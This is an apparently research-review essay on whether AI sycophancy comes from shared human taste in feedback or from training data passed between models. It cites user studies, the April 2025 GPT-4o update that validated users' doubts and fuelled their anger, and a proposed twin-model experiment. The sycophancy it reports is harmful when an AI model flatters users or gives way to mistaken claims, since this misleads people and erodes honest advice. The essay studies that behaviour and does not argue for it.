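People tend to rate an AI model more highly when it takes their side. Cheng and colleagues, who also compared 11 models, showed this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit quarrels where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

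Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and rated their likelihood of using the model again about 13% higher. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving model trusted its ability 8% more and its morals 9% more. When participants wrote to the other person in their quarrel, 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

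Approving replies got higher ratings whether participants believed a person or an AI had written them, so the preference isn't specific to chatbots. Participants also often called the approving model "objective" or "fair". Raters who can't tell approval from fairness could reward approval even when told to reward honest answers.

The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 suggests how a company's own users could teach a model to flatter. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which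 had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

None of this required a competitor's data. The company released the new model because a small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

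The episode isn't a clean test, though. Several things changed at once and OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test, so OpenAI published no figure for how much the clicks contributed. Its main reward signal had also been restraining sycophancy, so a company's own rewards can work against flattery as well as for it. Many users also complained publicly about the same model the trial users had liked.

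The five sycophantic assistants of 2023 are also evidence for shared human taste, because most of them were built too early to have learned much from other companies' chatbots. But Meta trained Llama 2's reward models partly on Anthropic's preference data, so the five assistants have at most two clearly separate origins, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How much agreement people want

People may like agreement only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was unmodified, one was told to put accuracy first, and two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version stayed right on 81.9% of questions, the unmodified version on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7%. The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions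 with one of the four versions, and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written.

Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the unmodified one. Each version had only about 50 participants per study, so the researchers could have missed a small difference.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that extra sycophancy could put people off. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and discussed some of them with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. Participants found this version less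 useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The average sycophancy of these models was close to that of the ordinary chatbot and showed no clear upward trend over time. If every company adjusts its models to what users like, the models could end up alike without any shared data. But an average can hide large differences. In the 14-model comparison, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from almost zero to nearly half, so users' tastes evidently leave developers a lot of freedom.

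These results are easier to reconcile with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues if people dislike criticism more than they enjoy flattery. Those experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Disliking criticism would be enough to bias preference data, since a rater only has to choose the less critical of two answers. This bias would push a candid model to say fewer unwelcome things, but it might do little to make an already agreeable model more flattering.

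*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a result that doesn't fit this reading. In one of its studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People may therefore want more agreement when looking for company than when they have a decision to make.

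### The case for shared history

The best argument for shared history is that the human preferences recorded in datasets seem too weak to explain how sycophantic models are. Raters in the audited datasets favoured validating answers only modestly, and much of that preference was for validating users who were right. When researchers tested the training stages of three open model families, preference optimization usually added little sycophancy. Much of it must have come from somewhere else, and frontier models had written a good part of the earlier training data.

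Developers also share sources of training data. OLMo 3, SmolLM3 and Instella-MoE all learned from answers by the same two Qwen models, and Anthropic counted well over 100 million exchanges in which competitors collected Claude's outputs. The teacher experiments show that such data can matter even when it looks harmless. A student's flip rate ranged from 0.2% to 38% when only the two teachers changed, although the labels in the original data didn't reward agreement with false beliefs. Human taste can't explain that range, because no person rated the answers.

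The best-known example of a trait passing through neutral data, the transfer of animal preferences through number sequences, is weaker evidence than it first appears. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the transfer is strongest with a mid-sized LoRA adapter and vanishes when training updates all the weights. The transfer also depends on the prompt. Student models trained under Qwen's standard system prompt to favour wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4% of their answers when tested under the same prompt, but in only about 13% when tested without it, compared with 8.9% before training. A company that trained on a competitor's outputs and then released its model with a different system prompt would probably lose most of such an effect.

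Blank and colleagues' results don't have this weakness, but they still don't explain where sycophancy began. Shared history can explain how it spreads, since a student model can learn it from its teacher, and the teacher from an earlier teacher, but some model in the chain must have learned it another way.

### Taste depends on who is asked, and how

The shared-taste explanation assumes that different developers would measure roughly the same preference. Existing datasets give little reason to expect that, since raters favoured validation far more in some of the audited datasets than in others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what they are asked to judge.

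Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found similar conflicts across seven preference datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks numerical representations of text into a small set of readable features, to find how paired answers differ. They then tested which features predicted the raters' choices, controlling for answer length. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred answers that didn't. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points, but HH-RLHF's workers preferred refusals when a request was violent or illegal.

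The answers raters choose between can matter as much as the raters themselves, because raters can't show a preference for candour if none of the answers is candid. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers that reflected different values, so its answers differed more in content.

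Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that annotators for the Community Alignment dataset had almost no overall preference for answers that validated users' claims. Movva and colleagues found that the same annotators preferred optimistic answers that left out criticism, by 12 percentage points. The two results are compatible, because an answer can be optimistic without endorsing the user's claims. But a developer who trained on this data might get a model that rarely endorses false claims and also rarely points out problems.

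*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that typical individual raters in PRISM and another dataset, PluriHarms, also often scored similar prompts inconsistently. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) suggests that people in collectivist cultures may welcome flattery as a sign of loyalty, while people in individualist cultures care more about whether it is sincere. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues can't test this hypothesis because all their participants lived in the United States.

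Shared taste is therefore a plausible explanation mainly for developers who ask similar people similar questions. Many probably do, since it is easy to ask users to click a thumb or pick the better of two answers. Developers who tune their models to rank well on Chatbot Arena are also trying to please the same voters, even if they never download the votes. These developers' models could then share a bias that comes from collecting feedback in the same way, and a different method might avoid it.

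### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations, one stable human taste and inheritance through training data, make different predictions in four situations. The table shows these predictions for the simple form of each explanation.

| Situation | If shared taste is responsible | If shared history is responsible | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer collects its own feedback from scratch | Training on it makes the model about as sycophantic as others | Training on it adds little sycophancy | Partial: GPT-4o became more sycophantic after OpenAI added its users' clicks, but other things changed too |
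| Raters come from other countries or get other instructions | They favour agreement about as much | Preferences may differ, and models trained on them would differ too | Labels only: preferences vary widely between datasets |
| Two students learn from one teacher | They are no more alike than students of different teachers | Both change in the same direction and give way on the same questions | Direction: yes, for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Same questions: untested |
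| Models of separate descent answer the same prompts | They are sycophantic at similar rates and in similar places | They are alike only where the questions themselves make them so | Untested, because the descent of most released models is unknown |

The clearest result, for two students of one teacher, favours shared training history. For Tülu 3, the Qwen answers and the official preference data had opposite effects on the same starting model. A taste common to all raters can't explain this difference. However, the experiment covers only deliberately unequal teachers, one kind of sycophancy and small open models.

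The results for different raters are evidence against the simple form of shared taste, but they are less informative about shared history. Nobody has trained otherwise identical models on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and compared their sycophancy. Training could amplify or erase a small difference between datasets. The closest test is the rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which changing an AI judge's instructions had a consistent but small effect.

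The last situation is hard to test because few models have truly separate training histories. Most recent base models were trained on web text that includes chatbot transcripts, and many developers train on answers from frontier models. Huang and Cai's study of 30 lineages comes closest, but it didn't record which lineages shared teachers or preference data, so it can't be used to distinguish inherited weaknesses from accidental ones.

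### A bias that enters once and is copied

Both explanations could be true of different periods. Suppose raters taught ChatGPT to agree with its users in 2022, other developers trained their models on its answers, and those models generated training data for the next generation. Human taste would then explain where the bias came from, and shared training history would explain why it persists in models whose own raters barely reward it.

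This mixed account fits several findings that are hard to explain by shared training history or shared human taste alone. The assistants of 2023 were sycophantic when there was little chatbot text to copy. Later open models were already sycophantic when their preference training began, and that training often made them only slightly more so. This would make sense if their fine-tuning data came from models that had already adapted to human raters.

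Copying could also make a small bias larger. Suppose training on each company's ratings adds 0.3 to the log-odds that a model agrees with a false belief. A model that agreed 10% of the time before this training would agree 13% of the time after it. If a second company copied that model exactly and trained the copy on its own ratings, and a third company did the same with the second company's model, the third model would agree about 21% of the time. An audit of any one company's data would still find only a small bias.

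There is little sign that sycophancy accumulates steadily in practice. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend, and a newer version of Meta's Llama was much less sycophantic than an older one. But companies have tried to reduce sycophancy since 2025, which may hide some accumulation. Copying is also inexact, and a student model may become more or less sycophantic than its teacher, depending on which model it learns to move away from.

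If the mixed account is right, a model's sycophancy should follow its teachers' sycophancy more closely than its own raters' preferences, except in models that had no AI teacher. Testing this would require records that companies don't publish.

### Agreement learned from ordinary text

Models might also learn to agree from human writing, before developers train them on ratings or on another chatbot's answers. Some base models already agree with views stated in the prompt. Since developers pre-train on much the same public text, models with no common teacher, judge or preference data could pick up the same habit. That text is also a shared source, but developers could not remove its influence by replacing their preference data.

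Pre-training text explains some forms of sycophancy better than others. The base models that Yao and colleagues tested mostly kept their answers when a user objected, so giving way in conversation probably comes largely from fine-tuning. Pre-training text also can't easily explain excessive endorsement of users, because a model that only imitated human advice would endorse users about as often as people do, and the 11 models did so more than twice as often. It could still contribute indirectly if models learn to write like people who are paid to be agreeable, such as customer-service staff.

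Sycophancy can also be a side effect of training for another goal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and make them more sycophantic. Companies that all want a friendly assistant could each end up with a sycophantic one, even if they share no data and their raters don't prefer agreement as such.

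### Why the cause matters to developers

If shared training history is to blame, a company has a good chance of reducing sycophancy by discarding its inherited data and paying for new human judgments. The new raters would have their own quirks but would not bring back the old ones. If shared human taste is to blame, new judgments collected in the same way would bring back the same bias. The company would have to change what it asks, for example by having independent experts judge answers or by asking users weeks later whether the advice helped. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

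Developers can also correct the judgments they already have. To improve safety, Movva and colleagues found Chatbot Arena examples in which voters had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, and reversed up to 1,000 of these labels. A small reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original labels and 25% expected by chance. The two models were about equally accurate on other tests. Researchers have not yet tested a similar correction for sycophancy, which would be harder because someone would first have to decide which users were wrong.

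If sycophancy comes from both shared training history and shared human taste, a company would need to fix the answers used in supervised fine-tuning first, then the preference judgments. If the answers weren't fixed first, better judgments would have to work against a habit the model had already learned. But cleaning the fine-tuning data wouldn't be enough for long if the company then trained on clicks that favour agreement.

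If models are sycophantic because people share a taste for flattery, every company would also have to resist the temptation to please its own users. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, because users prefer sycophantic models, and they suggest that regulators require audits before release. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more hopeful, since their participants didn't want a chatbot more sycophantic than the ordinary one. Neither study shows that users would reward a company for making its models more candid.

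### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could separate these explanations by training models that differ only in the source of one kind of data. Parts of this experiment have been done. Blank and colleagues changed only the teachers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed only the judge's rubric. The Tülu 3 team changed only the judge but didn't test for sycophancy. The remaining step is to change the human raters and train models on the resulting ratings.

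The base model should be one that its developer pre-trained on text from before ChatGPT's release, so that it hasn't already learned from chatbot transcripts. Each twin would get the same prompts, the same amount of training and the same settings. They would differ in two ways:

- **Who wrote the fine-tuning answers.** People, one frontier model, or a second frontier model from another company.
- **Who judged the preference pairs.** The original HH-RLHF workers, new raters with the same instructions, new raters told to check facts before choosing, or an AI judge.

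New raters can judge the same preference pairs, because HH-RLHF includes both answers along with the original choice. But the original workers judged replies to their own messages, while new raters would be reading other people's conversations and may care less about being agreed with. The researchers would also need a set of pairs in which new workers write their own messages and judge the replies, to see whether a difference comes from the raters or from whether they wrote the messages.

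Training every combination would take 12 models, or 36 with three runs of each. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained 41 for their rubric experiment, so the scale is realistic for small models. Changing one source at a time would take fewer models but could miss combined effects, as in the GPT-4o update, where each change had looked good alone. The repeats should use newly generated answers from the frontier models, not just new random training settings. In the number-sequence experiments, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that results varied more with the generated data than with the training run.

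The main result would be how much of the increase in sycophancy returns when new people do the judging. If *L* is the log-odds that a model gives way to a mistaken user, then

share that returns = (*L*(new raters) − *L*(before)) / (*L*(original raters) − *L*(before))

A share near 1 would support shared taste, and a share near 0 would mean that the bias was specific to the original workers. Suppose a model gives way 10% of the time before preference training, 23% after training on the original choices and 17% after training on the new ones. The share is 7/13, or about 0.54, so just over half of the bias would come back with new raters. Results from the raters who had to check facts would show whether the bias also survives a change of instructions. If the original choices raised the rate very little, the share would be too uncertain to interpret, but the small rise would be evidence that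 this dataset isn't an important source of the bias.

The fine-tuning answers provide a separate test. If twins that learned from the frontier models are much more sycophantic than those that learned from people, regardless of who judged their preference pairs, then inheritance matters more than feedback. If the twins that learned from people are already sycophantic before any preference training, ordinary text becomes a more likely source. If the twins that learned from the frontier models start out more sycophantic, and training on any set of judgments makes all the twins more so, the mixed account would fit best.

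Researchers should also compare which questions lead each twin to give in to a user's objection. Some pairs of twins would share only a teacher, and others only a set of judgments. If one kind of pair overlaps more on these questions, after correcting for chance and difficulty, that would suggest its shared source has the more distinctive effect. The test should include cases where the user is right, because otherwise a twin that resists every objection would look like a success.

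Experiments on small twins can't show how much each cause contributed to sycophancy in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers use far more data and more kinds of reward. Those companies could run the same experiment on their own models. OpenAI, for example, could retrain the April 2025 update without the signal from users' clicks, keep every other change, and publish how much of the sycophancy remained.
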